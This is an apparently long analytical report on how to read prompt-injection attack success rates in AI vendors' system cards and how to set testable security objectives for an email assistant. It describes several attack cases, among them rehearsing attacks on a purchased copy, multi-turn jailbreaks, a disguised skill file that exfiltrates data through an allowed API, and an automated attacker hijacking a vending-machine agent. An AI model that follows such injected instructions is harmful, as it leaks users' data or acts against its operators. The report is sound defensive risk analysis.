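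Clustering makes no difference to an attacker who sends one email to each of many companies. If he writes to a thousand email assistants and 3.1% of such emails work, he can expect about 31 successes however they are distributed. The average success rate per attempt is therefore the right figure for estimating losses from bulk attacks.

The published 20% average matters much less for a single company facing a persistent attacker. In the simple case above, 15 emails would succeed about 90% of the time if the company's assistant is in a vulnerable situation, and never if it is in an immune one. A builder can find out which situation applies only by testing the product with its own tools, instructions and typical tasks.

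### What no successes in 129 scenarios means

A result of zero does not mean that the true rate is zero. Suppose each browser scenario has probability $p$ of breaking within ten attempts. The probability that none of 129 scenarios breaks is $(1-p)^{129}$, which falls to 5% when

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/129} \approx 0.023.$$

At 95% confidence, up to about 2.3% of scenarios could therefore still be breakable. Counting all 1,290 attempts as separate tests would wrongly make this upper limit ten times lower, because attempts on the same scenario tend to succeed or fail together. A tester needs 299 scenarios without a success to support a claim that less than 1% are breakable, and about 3,000 to support a claim of less than 0.1%.

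The calculation also assumes that the 129 scenarios are a random sample of the situations the product will face. But Anthropic's team chose the scenarios, and attackers won't pick situations at random either. If the product can be broken in 2% of situations, an attacker who can try many kinds of page and many goals will look for those situations.

The results for Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 are stronger evidence that auto mode works than the absence of successful attacks against Opus 5. Only about 48 attempts succeeded against Opus 5 without safeguards, so auto mode had few successful attacks to stop. Without safeguards, about 380 attempts succeeded against Mythos 5 and about 400 against Opus 4.8. Auto mode reduced those numbers to zero for Mythos 5 and one for Opus 4.8.

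However, the card does not state whether the red-teamers could adjust their attacks to get past auto mode. The detectors Nasr and colleagues tested also looked strong until attackers could tune their attacks against them. Tests on 129 scenarios, with an attacker whose knowledge of the defenses is unknown, fall well short of supporting The Decoder's suggestion that Opus 5 may have solved browser-based injection.

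A perfect score can also become outdated. In February 2026, according to VentureBeat, Opus 4.6 resisted every attack in a constrained coding test. Five months later, Shade's attacks on the newer Opus 4.8 succeeded in 23 of 40 coding scenarios. The newer model may have been less resistant, but more likely the test had become harder.

### Are the test attackers harsher than real ones?

Anthropic argues that its adaptive tests overstate the danger. In these tests, the attacker optimises its attacks directly on the scenarios and gets up to 200 attempts at each. A real attacker usually does not know how the target has set up its agent, and repeated attempts make detection more likely.

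This argument is good when a stranger attacks one company's email assistant. He can't see the system prompt, the list of tools or the other emails in the inbox, and he isn't told why an attack failed. Two hundred strange emails from one address would probably attract attention.

Failed attempts are less likely to expose an attacker when anyone can buy the product. An attacker can subscribe to the same browser agent as the victim, rehearse on their own account until an attack works, and then publish it on a web page. The victim sees only the version that works, although the provider might notice the rehearsals.

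The coding test was in one respect easier to withstand than a real attack, because Shade learned its attacks on earlier models before using them on Opus 5, while a real attacker can practise on Opus 5 itself. Nasr and colleagues' results with human attackers also suggest that skilled people would find attacks that an automated tool misses.

Attack success rates are also hard to compare between companies. Anthropic ran the Gray Swan attacks on Claude without extra safeguards, but tested competitors' models through their public services, which may include safeguards. The most resistant model from another company was Meta's Muse Spark, with an attack success rate of 16.5% within 15 attempts. The difference in set-up would if anything favour the competitors, so it does not explain Claude's lead. But Anthropic published the comparison, and its models might do less well on a test that a competitor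 chose.

A hostile user has an advantage over someone who plants text in an email, because the user can keep trying after the model refuses. Cisco, which sells AI security products, tested 15 models with about 30,000 single prompts and 7,000 multi-turn attacks. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports that the attack success rate against GPT-5.4 rose from 2.7% with single prompts to 24.7% with multi-turn attacks. For Claude Opus 4.6, it rose from 3.6% to 16.2%.

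Cisco's tests mostly measured jailbreaks, since they covered content such as hate speech and specialised advice. Three Amazon models were less vulnerable in long conversations than to single prompts. An attacker who can continue after the first prompt should do at least as well as one who has to stop there, so the two sets of prompts must differ in more than length. The results still show that a single-prompt score can be a very poor measure of a chatbot's resistance to its own users. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) reports that switching on reasoning roughly halved the success rate of multi-turn attacks on xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast. Cisco did not find this difference in any public benchmark or model card it reviewed.

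### Why GPT-5.6 Sol has several rates

Sol, the most capable of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models, has an attack success rate of 0.05%, 3.77% or 20.0%, depending on the test. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains how it measured the first two, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives the figures.

| Test | Attacker and count | Sol | Terra | Luna |
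|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | GPT-Red, average attempt | 0.05% | not given | not given |
| Indirect injection | GPT-Red, average attempt | 3.77% | 3.32% | 2.94% |
| Gray Swan benchmark | Competition attacks, within 15 attempts | 20.0% | 30.4% | 43.9% |

Sol had trained on GPT-Red's attacks. That may help explain the very low direct rate, but not why the indirect rate is 75 times higher, since GPT-Red wrote the attacks in both tests.

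Where the attack appears probably matters more. In the direct test, GPT-Red plays a user who tries to override the system prompt, so the model only has to prioritize the developer's instructions over the user's. In the indirect test, the attack is inside a tool result that the model needs, so a command can look like part of the task.

Most of the gap between 3.77% and 20.0% comes from the number of attempts. A single attempt on the Gray Swan benchmark succeeds 3.1% of the time, which is close to GPT-Red's average. The tasks are similar because OpenAI based its indirect scenarios on an earlier competition from the same series. The similar results from two different attackers are some evidence that a single injection succeeds against Sol about 3% of the time on such tasks.

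Attack success rates are only limited evidence about real attackers, because the two tests rank the three GPT-5.6 models in opposite orders. Luna was the most resistant against GPT-Red and by far the least resistant on the Gray Swan benchmark. The differences against GPT-Red are small and may reflect the choice of scenarios, but a company choosing a model would still reach opposite conclusions from the two tests.

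OpenAI's card also gives scores for known attacks, where 1 means the model resisted all of them. Sol scored 1.000 on attacks through connectors, which link ChatGPT to services such as email, and 0.910 on stronger attacks through search and function calls. A vendor could truthfully advertise either score. TechRepublic warns that none of the GPT-Red percentages is the probability of a breach in a working product. That probability also depends on how often attacks arrive, what the agent can do and which other safeguards are in place.

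### Results for newer models

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, reports that the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the card. Anthropic also warns that the model is more likely than its predecessors to follow some malicious instructions, and that it refused malicious requests in coding and computer use less often than any other model Anthropic evaluated. Better resistance to hijacking by third parties therefore does not always come with better resistance to misuse by a model's own users.

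Results for Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheaper model released in October, also depend on the test. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026), it roughly matched Anthropic's strongest models against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. But it did worse than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on the Gray Swan benchmark, mostly because of attacks through graphical interfaces.

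*GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct and 97.13% of indirect injections. These figures come second-hand from a small news site. If OpenAI measured them the same way as before, the attack success rate fell from 0.05% to 0.01% for direct injections and from 3.77% to 2.87% for indirect ones. Progress on indirect injection, which matters most for an email assistant, would then be fairly slow.

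Developers replace models so quickly that an attack success rate may describe a product that customers no longer use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) was published on 3 September, eight weeks after the GPT-5.6 card, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on 17 November. Tests change as well. Anthropic's earlier browser test, which gave the attacker 100 attempts per environment, produced an 8.0% success rate against Opus 4.5 without safeguards. The July test allowed ten attempts and produced a 31.5% rate against the newer Opus 4.8. In the earlier test, Anthropic counted only attacks that the model encountered, whereas in July it chose environments where the model always saw the attack. These two figures therefore don't show whether Opus 4.8 was more or less resistant than Opus 4.5.

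New attacks can also turn a good score into a bad one, because a model may have an attack success rate of zero when the test lacks the attack that would work. In *FrontierBreach*, PromptArmor, a company that sells AI security services, claims that its test succeeds against models from every major provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which it says no other known benchmark had broken. The company has an interest in showing that agents are vulnerable, but its claim fits the experience of Nasr and colleagues.

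### What a usable rate includes

A builder can learn very little from an attack success rate without knowing what the attacker could do, which configuration it attacked and what the percentage counts. "Opus 5 has an attack success rate of 0.56%" omits all three. With those details, the result is that in July 2026, an automated attacker that had trained on earlier models made 200 attempts in each of 40 coding scenarios against Opus 5 with extended thinking and no added safeguards. It succeeded in 0.56% of attempts and broke 13 of the 40 scenarios at least once.

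The builder also needs to know how the testers chose the scenarios and whether the attacker could see and adapt to every safeguard. The number of scenarios matters as much as the rate, since zero successes in 14 scenarios is compatible with a true success rate of almost 20%. As Help Net Security advises, a count of successful attacks should come with the number of different techniques that produced them. Results for each kind of attack are even more useful. Cisco recommends publishing them because models with similar average results can respond very differently to a particular kind of attack, such as role-play.

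Testers should explain how they decided that an attack succeeded. Nasr and colleagues, for example, checked their successful attacks by hand. Along with the attack success rate, testers should report benign utility and the number of false alarms for the same configuration.

With that information, a builder can judge how closely the test resembles the product. The email assistant's builder would look for a test with indirect injections in emails and files, an agent with a send function, and attackers who can rehearse on their own copy. The 0.05% for direct injections would not help, and the browser results would help only a little.

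### Comparing published rates with realistic attacks

We can't yet tell from recorded attacks whether published success rates are good predictions. *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reports that OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of common software weaknesses, still ranks prompt injection as the greatest risk to LLM applications even though recorded incidents are limited. Few incidents might mean that defences work, that attackers have not tried hard, or that victims have not noticed.

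An experiment run by testers with no stake in the result could answer the question sooner. They would pick perhaps twenty agent products whose published attack success rates range from near zero to tens of per cent, and record in advance what each rate predicts. They would test each product on at least 300 tasks drawn from real use, so that if no attack succeeded, they could support a claim that the success rate is below 1%. The developers would not see the tasks beforehand, and every product would run with its normal safeguards.

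Each product would face three groups of attackers. The first could send a single message and would not learn the result. The second could buy the product and practise on their own account before attacking the target. The third would know the full design of the defence and could query it freely, as Nasr and colleagues recommend for human red-teamers. All three would have fixed budgets of time and money. The testers would pay more for breaking the products with the lowest published attack success rates, since attackers would otherwise concentrate on the easy ones. They would publish the success rate for each number of attempts, the scenarios broken and the cost of the first success.

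If the products with the lowest published attack success rates also best resisted attackers who rehearsed, builders could use those rates to choose models and estimate losses, and the case for hardening would be much stronger. If rehearsal broke most products regardless of their published rates, builders would have to assume that a determined attacker will succeed, and rely on limits outside the model. Published rates might also predict the success of single, blind messages but not of rehearsed ones. A company could then use them to estimate its losses from bulk email, but not to decide whether the assistant may open files worth the effort of stealing.

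## How to decide how much remaining risk is acceptable

A company can't decide whether to launch its email assistant from the attack success rate alone, even if the rate is perfectly accurate. Someone has to decide whether 0.2% is low enough, and the four approaches lead to different answers. Builders who rely on hardening want a rate so low that few attackers persist. Willison, who considers blocking 99% of attacks a failing grade, would ask which outcomes ordinary code prevents. Supporters of damage limitation look at the size of the loss, and people who would leave the LLM out start from outcomes they would not accept at any attack success rate.

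Much of this disagreement goes away if a team judges each outcome separately. A company might accept that one attack in fifty puts a false statement in a summary, but accept none that open the payroll file.

### Writing the objective

The team starts by listing its assets, meaning whatever an attack could damage. The email assistant's assets include the mailbox, the company files, the user's authority over colleagues and the staff time that the product saves. The team can usefully check its list against the eight security objectives in Natanzi and Tang's survey, because a team that thinks only about leaks will miss other losses. Under availability, for example, the survey lists "denial-of-wallet" attacks, which run up the victim's computing bill. An email that makes the assistant search files endlessly would do that. Under integrity, the survey includes an agent's stored memories, so a false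 bank account in the assistant's notes counts as damage even before anyone has paid into it.

After listing the sources and sinks, the team writes a threat model covering who might attack, what they control, what they know and how many attempts they get. Natanzi and Tang describe seven kinds of attacker, and three matter most for this product. An outsider can write emails and documents that the assistant will read. An adaptive attacker can submit many queries and learn from the replies. A dishonest employee can type prompts directly. One person can play several roles, for instance by subscribing to the product, practising attacks on it and then emailing the victim. The team should also record which attackers it has left out. If it leaves protection against tampering with the model's weights to the model's developer, it needs some assurance that the developer is dealing with it.

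Next, the team assumes that the attack has worked. David C advises treating the worst case as an attacker with direct access to the tools, so the team writes down the most harmful thing a stranger could do with each one. It does the same for combinations of tools, since file search leaks nothing until the assistant can also send mail. The attacker controls the model's tool calls but not the code that checks them, so a limit of thirty messages a day still holds. The team doesn't discuss likelihood at this stage, so that it won't dismiss a disastrous outcome because the model did well in a test.

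Finally, the team sorts the outcomes and names the person who accepts the remaining risk. David C wants whoever owns the risk to know that no product can remove it. That person should be able to withdraw the assistant and should pay for its failures from their own budget. If a sales director gets the credit for the launch and the security team gets the blame for a leak, neither has a reason to weigh the assistant's benefits fairly against its risks.

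### Hard limits and rate targets

A hard limit is an outcome that code must make impossible. A rate target is a stated maximum for how often an outcome is measured to occur. To choose between them, the team asks whether it could tolerate the outcome even rarely, and whether ordinary code can prevent it without interpreting text.

The team sets a hard limit on any intolerable outcome that code can prevent. If code cannot prevent the outcome, the team has to remove the ability that makes it possible or keep the LLM out of that function. Tolerable outcomes get rate targets, unless a hard limit would barely reduce usefulness. The table applies these rules to the email assistant, with illustrative numbers.

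| Outcome | Kind of objective | What the team commits to |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll or medical files leak from the file store | Hard limit | The assistant's credential cannot open them |
| Data leaves through a remote image | Hard limit | The window never loads remote images |
| A hijacked assistant copies the whole file store | Hard limit | The file server releases at most ten files per session |
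| Other confidential text reaches an outsider | Rate target | Under 0.2% of test tasks, with ten attempts at each |
| A summary repeats an attacker's lie | Rate target | Under 2% of test tasks, with ten attempts at each |
| The assistant fails an honest request | Rate target | At most 22% of a sample of real requests |

The first limit protects the payroll files but not copies of their contents stored elsewhere. If a payroll clerk emailed the user a salary list, only the rate target protects the copy in the user's mailbox. A team can easily overlook such copies and believe it has ruled out a leak.

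The two kinds of objective also need different evidence. Engineers check a hard limit by inspecting the code and permissions, and a single successful attack shows that the limit doesn't hold. They check a rate target by running a large sample of attacks. The target means little unless it specifies the test, because a team could otherwise meet it by choosing weak attackers.

### A vague objective and a testable one

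A typical vague objective reads: "The assistant will be secure against prompt injection and will protect confidential data." No test could show that the team had missed it, because it names no attacker, outcome or frequency. A testable version is longer:

> An outside attacker may send the user any number of emails. He knows the product's full design and has practised attacks using his own account. Whatever he writes, the assistant cannot open payroll or medical files, load a remote image, or open more than ten files in a session. In a test on 1,500 tasks drawn from real use, with ten attack attempts on each, no confidential text reaches an outside address. With every safeguard on, the assistant completes at least 78% of ordinary requests. The operations director accepts the remaining risk until 30 June, or until the model, the tools or the permissions change.

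The number of tasks follows from the 0.2% target, by the same calculation as for the browser tests of Opus 5. If no task out of 1,500 fails, the team can be 95% confident that the true share is below

$$1 - 0.05^{1/1500} \approx 0.2\%,$$

provided that the tasks resemble those the product will meet. One success would mean missing the target. The test requires 15,000 attempts, so most would have to come from an automated attacker. A team that can afford only 300 tasks can support a claim of 1% at best. It could compensate by lowering the limit on files per session.

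This version does not cover the dishonest employee. That case needs a separate statement because the employee types the attack directly and already has access to some of the files.

### Two hijacks a year, or five thousand

Suppose 10,000 people use the assistant and together receive 300,000 messages a day from outside. One message in 100,000 is hostile, and 0.2% of hostile messages hijack the assistant. The expected number of hijacks in a year is

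$$365 \times 300{,}000 \times \frac{1}{100{,}000} \times 0.002 \approx 2.2.$$

An individual user has about one chance in 4,600 of being hit in a year, a risk most people would ignore. The company's chance of at least one hijack in that year is $1 - e^{-2.2}$, or about 89%, if attacks arrive independently. A provider with a thousand companies like this as customers should expect six hijacks a day. Reducing the company's chance to about 10% would require that no more than about one attack in 10,000 succeed. Supporting a claim that the success rate is that low would take roughly 30,000 test tasks without a successful attack.

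If each hijack costs £20,000, as in the earlier comparison of three defences, the company would lose about £44,000 a year. A product that saves 10,000 people even a few minutes a week is worth far more, so the risk looks easy to accept.

Now suppose an attacker sends one email to every user. At a success rate of 0.2%, he hijacks 20 assistants. But that rate is an average over many attacks, and he can choose which one to send. Perhaps one attack text in 250 works half the time and the others never work:

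$$\frac{1}{250} \times \frac{1}{2} = 0.2\%.$$

If an attacker tries texts at random on his own account, he will need about 500 attempts on average before one succeeds. That text works half the time, so sending it to all 10,000 users hijacks about 5,000 assistants. This success rate is plausible, since OpenAI's restructuring email worked equally often when the user's request was broad.

If the probability of such a campaign in any year is $q$, the expected number of hijacks becomes

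$$2.2 + 5{,}000\,q.$$

If $q$ is 1%, which is a guess, campaigns add an average of 50 hijacks a year to the original two. At £20,000 per hijack, one campaign would cost £100 million, so the expected loss would rise from £44,000 to more than £1 million a year. Campaigns would add less to the expected loss than ordinary attacks do only if they happened less than once in about 2,300 years.

The expected loss is also the wrong figure for a company that a £100 million loss would bankrupt, because it cannot spread one bad year over a hundred ordinary ones. An insurer can average car thefts because one theft rarely causes another, but here a single text causes all 5,000 losses at once. The person who accepts the risk should therefore see both the expected loss from ordinary attacks and the loss from one successful attack that is copied. The second figure depends very little on the average success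 rate of attacks, so a better benchmark score may not reduce it.

### What a cap changes

A per-user cap limits the harm from each hijack. With a cap of ten files per session, two hijacks that each last one session expose at most about 20 files, but the campaign could still expose 50,000 files.

A cap on all users together limits how many of those hijacks do harm. Suppose the provider lets the 10,000 assistants send a combined total of $R$ attachments an hour to addresses that are new to the user, and needs $t$ hours to stop a campaign. If each hijacked assistant tries to send one file to such an address, the number of leaks $H$ satisfies

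$$H \le \min(Na,\; Rt),$$

where $N$ is the number of users and $a$ is the success rate. With $R = 100$ and $t = 3$, at most 300 files leak, compared with 5,000 without the cap. An automatic freeze would shorten $t$ further. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports a warning from a NIST workshop that automated attacks may unfold faster than people can respond, which is a good reason not to wait for someone to read an alert.

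Honest users share the allowance, so their attachments are delayed while an attack uses it up. A vandal could trigger a freeze on purpose. A patient thief could send ten files an hour and collect all 5,000 in three weeks. The cap gives the provider time, but somebody still has to notice the theft. The cap also doesn't account for the value of each file, so the company still needs hard limits for the few documents it could not accept losing.

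### What standards and laws require

David C matched his advice to TS 104 223, a specification from ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body. The specification sets out 13 principles and 72 provisions, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ETSI Unveils New Baseline Requirements for Securing AI*. National standards bodies voted to approve its successor, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), as a full European standard, EN 304 223. They had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it as a national standard.

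The ETSI standard requires developers and operators to design AI systems that withstand adversarial attacks, to analyse threats, and to grant only the permissions a system needs. Operators, the organisations that deploy the system, such as the email assistant's customer, must choose controls "in line with their corporate risk tolerance". The standard also states that a higher level of risk will remain in AI systems even with controls in place. These provisions set no maximum attack success rate, so two companies running the same assistant could both conform even if one accepted ten times the risk of the other.

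The EU's AI Act is binding law, but its resilience requirements apply only to systems it classes as high-risk. *Article 15*, on the European Commission's website, requires these systems to achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. The article does not mention prompt injection, although it covers inputs designed to make a model err. Providers must declare how accurate a system is, but not how often attacks on it succeed. The Commission is to encourage benchmarks, but the article sets no numerical threshold. aai-institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* notes that the Act does not clearly define these terms.

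Article 15 does not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the article from August 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Verdantix's *The EU AI Act Omnibus* gives recruitment, credit and law enforcement as examples of the first group and medical devices as an example of the second. An assistant for ordinary office email would probably be in neither group, but David C's CV-scoring tool would probably be in the first.

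The same amendment comes closer to defining reasonable resilience in an unrelated rule, which from 2 December 2026 bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban covers a general image generator if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such material from it and the provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Under the explanatory text, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the outcome or sufficiently reduce its likelihood, taking foreseeable circumvention into account. The provider must also correct misuse that it observes or others report.

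A single successful jailbreak would therefore not automatically break the law, but ignoring a known jailbreak might. A similar rule for email assistants would require builders to keep up with known attacks and defences, but not to stop every attack. The word "sufficiently" still leaves a regulator or court to decide what rate of successful attacks is acceptable.

In the United States, NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) gives voluntary advice on agents that act outside their instructions. It defines a control incident as significant "uninstructed" action and excludes actions that an adversary directed. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that an agent following a prompt injection counts as instructed, so an email assistant hijacked this way falls outside the definition. Some of the advice would still suit it, such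 as granting minimal access and deploying only when leadership is satisfied after a risk assessment.

Other American work may fill this gap. NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), a draft open for comment until 18 December, focuses on attacks on agents and defines terms that later standards can use. NIST is also planning sets of security controls for LLM assistants, single agents and groups of agents. OWASP ranks the risks to LLM applications, with prompt injection at the top. Builders can use the ranking to decide which risks to consider first, but not how much of each risk to accept.

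### Who should decide

The builder knows the product best. It can test the product with thousands of attacks, fix every copy at once and detect attack campaigns that target several customers. But it profits from launching early, while others bear most of the losses. It also may not know how sensitive each customer's data is, such as whether a file store holds recipes or medical records.

ETSI refers to corporate risk tolerance, which leaves the decision largely with the customer. That makes sense where the customer owns the files and bears the losses, since a company may take risks with its own money. But few customers can run 15,000 attacks, so they depend on the builder's figures, which can differ enormously from one test to another, as they did for GPT-5.6 Sol. The quality of the customer's decision therefore depends on what the builder discloses, and ETSI accordingly requires developers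 to tell operators about threats that the developers cannot resolve.

Some of the people with the most to lose have no contract with either company. For example, the assistant may open a spreadsheet containing an employee's salary or an inbox containing a client's complaint. The ETSI standard requires operators to warn the product's users about unresolved threats, but it doesn't require them to warn other people whose data passes through the system. It recommends supporting those people during and after an incident. Parnes (2026) argues in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* that the American guidance also leaves victims dangerously exposed, although one of the guidance's ten practices is to coordinate with affected parties.

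Asking for consent from everyone whose information appears in the files would not work, because any one of them could veto the product. No company could run an ordinary mail server if it needed that consent. It is more reasonable to let users refuse to connect their own mailboxes, if their employer allows it.

A regulator could protect people who have no say in how much risk is accepted, and require companies to report incidents they would rather hide. One argument against a regulator is that it may act too slowly. The EU has postponed Article 15 by sixteen months for some systems, while developers often replace their models within a few months. A legal limit on attack success rates would also have to specify a test, and developers would then train their models to pass it. General standards could avoid some of these problems by setting rules for how companies measure and document risk, with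 separate limits for fields such as medicine and banking.

Whether a customer may accept a risk should depend on who would bear the loss. A customer should be free to accept losses that fall on itself, as long as the builder has disclosed its test results in full. It has a much weaker claim to accept them on behalf of a patient or a protected witness, and the law could reasonably set limits there that no customer may waive. Most office email lies between these cases. It contains other people's names, complaints and telephone numbers, which matter to them but rarely ruin anyone if leaked. How strict the rules for email should be depends on how much harm such leaks do in practice.

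### Loss data that would narrow the disagreement

One company cannot learn the success rate of attacks from its own experience. A company that should expect 2.2 hijacks a year will still have none in about one year out of nine. If a hundred similar companies faced only isolated attacks, they would expect about 220 hijacks a year in total. That is enough to distinguish a success rate of 0.2% from one of 0.1%, assuming the companies noticed the hijacks and knew how many attacks had arrived.

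Companies would need to report what each incident cost, who bore the loss, how much they recovered and how many other assistants the same text had hijacked. They would also need to report how many messages their assistants processed, including in years without an incident, because a breach rate can't be calculated from the number of breaches alone. NIST plans to examine what incident reports should contain, according to MeriTalk. A register that adopted the October definition of a control incident would leave out every prompt injection, so hijacked assistants would need to be included in ordinary records of cyberattacks.

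If most losses came from isolated hijacks that cost a few thousand pounds each, customers could set their own targets for the hijack rate and insure against the remaining losses. If a few copied attacks caused most of the damage, each customer's average loss would be a poor guide to the risk, and the case for requiring providers to impose caps across all their customers would be much stronger. And if most of the harm fell on people outside the companies deploying the assistants, it would be hard to defend leaving the decision to those companies.

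## What evidence from operation would show resilience

Loss data from a whole industry would take years to collect, but a company that launches the email assistant in January needs to know by summer whether it is as resilient as the builder claimed. People who rely on hardening would want to see skilled attackers keep failing against the live product. Supporters of limits in code would rather inspect those limits, since a year without incidents may be luck. Supporters of damage limitation would look for attacks that got in but did little damage. People who would leave the LLM out accept none of this evidence when an outcome must never happen, because a good record cannot rule out a first failure.

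### Timing an attack

Suppose a hijacked assistant first acts on a hostile instruction at time $t_0$, someone recognises the attack at $t_1$, the attack can do no further harm after $t_2$, and a repair that passes a retest is in place at $t_3$. Then

$$\text{time to detect} = t_1 - t_0,\quad \text{time to contain} = t_2 - t_1,\quad \text{time to fix} = t_3 - t_1.$$

The time that matters for losses is $t_2 - t_0$. A company should record the slowest case as well as the median, because one hijack that runs for a month can do more harm than twenty that last a minute each.

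Average detection times from real incidents are too low because they leave out attacks that nobody noticed. Drills avoid this problem because the security team knows when each one began. In a drill, the team switches one assistant into a mode where it behaves as if hijacked and tries to send a decoy file to an outside address that the team controls. The staff on duty are not told that it is a drill. Some drills should take place at night.

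Drills also help estimate how many hijacks could have gone unnoticed in a year when staff found none. Suppose staff notice 12 of 40 drills, or 30%. If real hijacks are equally easy to notice, the chance of missing all $N$ hijacks is $(1-0.3)^N$, which is still about 6% when $N$ is eight. A year with no known hijacks could therefore have had eight, or more if attackers conceal their work better than the security team conceals its drills.

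Repairs can be slow. The ChatGPT flaw that Radware found took about three months to fix. The figure to ask for on OpenAI's Atlas training loop is the number of days between finding an attack and releasing a model that resists it.

### Measuring what a hijack achieves

The share of hijacks stopped before a sink is

$$s = \frac{\text{hijacks that something outside the model stopped}}{\text{all cases in which the model followed the attacker}}.$$

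A well-hardened model follows so few attacks that testers may wait a long time for enough cases to test the other defences. They can instead replace the model with a script that makes the most harmful tool calls it can. This tests the mail server's limits, the ten-minute hold and the alerts directly, regardless of how persuasive an attack is.

Even a high value of $s$ may not stop a persistent attacker. In the system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic gives coding results for the older Sonnet 4.6 with and without extra safeguards. With extended thinking, the safeguards cut successful attempts from 12.71% to 2.99%, a reduction of about three quarters. But the attacker had 200 attempts per scenario and still succeeded at least once in 32 of 40 scenarios, compared with 36 without the safeguards. Without extended thinking, the safeguards cut successful attempts by four fifths, but the attacker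 succeeded at least once in all 40 scenarios with or without them. The attacker had trained against Sonnet 4.6, so these rates are unusually high.

Engineers can determine the largest loss one hijack can cause mostly by reviewing the assistant's permissions. They list everything its credential can open, send or change, then have the script try to exceed each limit. The email assistant is limited to ten files per session, so they calculate the loss from the ten most valuable files the user can open, not ten average ones.

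### False alarms, approvals and logs

In the earlier example, 10,000 users received 300,000 outside messages a day, of which three were hostile. A detector that wrongly flags one harmless message in a thousand would raise 300 false alarms a day. Even if it caught all three attacks, 99% of its alarms would be false. Investigating each alarm for ten minutes would take 50 hours of staff time a day, so people would stop reading them. The company should count false alarms per day and compare them with the number its staff can investigate.

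For approvals, operators need to track how many requests each user sees in a week and what share of planted bad requests users refuse. A low number of requests does little good if users approve all of them.

Log coverage is the share of the assistant's actions that the company can reconstruct afterwards, including what the assistant had read and which check allowed the action. Because the assistant's own log can't be used to find actions missing from it, the company compares it with an independent record. If the mail server sent 10,000 messages for the assistant and the company can reconstruct 9,900 of them from the log, coverage is 99%. The other 100 are worth investigating, because an attack that bypassed the normal route would probably be among them.

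### Old attacks and the price of new ones

Recurrence is the share of attacks that work again after being fixed. A team measures it by keeping every successful attack, adding reworded versions that it never uses for training, and running them all before each release. OpenAI used such regression tests to check that GPT-6 Astra resisted jailbreaks found in earlier testing. Half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests came from an attacking model that had supplied no training data, which helps distinguish a real repair from memorised wording.

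The effort needed for a first break can be measured as the hours, attempts or money a capable attacker uses before one attack succeeds. If nobody succeeds, the result is a minimum, such as "more than 400 hours". A standing reward gives a market estimate of this effort, but only if skilled people compete for it, so an unclaimed £25,000 reward is weak evidence of resilience if only three people tried.

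The price has to be high compared with everything the attacker could gain. If an attack costs $C$ to develop and brings in $g$ from each hijacked assistant, it pays when

$$n\,a\,g > C,$$

where $n$ is the number of assistants targeted and $a$ is the share that the attack hijacks. With 10,000 assistants, a text that works half the time and a gain of only £10 from each, the attacker earns £50,000. A price of £25,000 would not put him off.

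### Tests on live systems

OpenAI's office has an AI-managed vending machine built by the company Andon Labs. An AI agent sets the prices, orders stock and handles customers' orders. OpenAI gave GPT-Red, its automated attacker, a description of the system and access to a close simulation of it, where GPT-Red could send attacks to the simulated agent and watch its tool calls. After refining its attacks there, it used them on the real machine and achieved all three of its goals. It cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, got the agent to order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancelled another customer's order.

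OpenAI disclosed the flaws and began testing new safeguards. The test covered one small product, but it confirms that attacks rehearsed on a copy can work on the original. It also shows that a price floor gives only partial protection. The system allowed no price below fifty cents, and GPT-Red did not try to go lower. But the agent could buy stock for over $100 and sell it for fifty cents, so the operator could lose about $100 on each such item. A cap on orders, or a rule against selling below cost, would have reduced the loss more than the price floor did.

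According to VentureBeat's March 2026 comparison, the outside security company PromptArmor found a different kind of gap in Claude Cowork within days of its launch. Cowork is Anthropic's agent for office work. In the attack, the user connects Cowork to a folder of confidential files, and the attacker gets a file disguised as a harmless add-on skill into that folder. Hidden instructions in the file lead Claude to send the user's data out through Anthropic's own API. The sandbox blocked most addresses but allowed that one, which shows that a list of allowed addresses can work as written and still let data out. The attack worked on a small Claude model and on Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model.

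Bug bounties pay outsiders for successful attacks. For Sonnet 5, Anthropic and Gray Swan ran a week-long bounty in which expert red-teamers competed for a pool of prizes across 11 new scenarios in tool use, coding and computer use. The organisers hid which model was behind each target, and each participant could submit at most one successful attack per scenario per model. The Sonnet 5 card gives neither the number of participants nor the prize money, so readers cannot use it to estimate the price of a successful attack.

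| Model | Attempts that succeeded | Average attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 0.19% | about 530 |
| Opus 4.8 | 0.19% | about 530 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1.41% | 71 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.08% | 32 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 6.66% | 15 |

In the competition, 14.29% of attempts against the weakest model succeeded. Because the rules limited successes but not failures, someone who failed 99 times before finding an attack had a success rate of 1%, even if the finished attack would have worked every time. These rates are therefore better evidence of how much effort it takes to find an attack than of how often the attack works once found.

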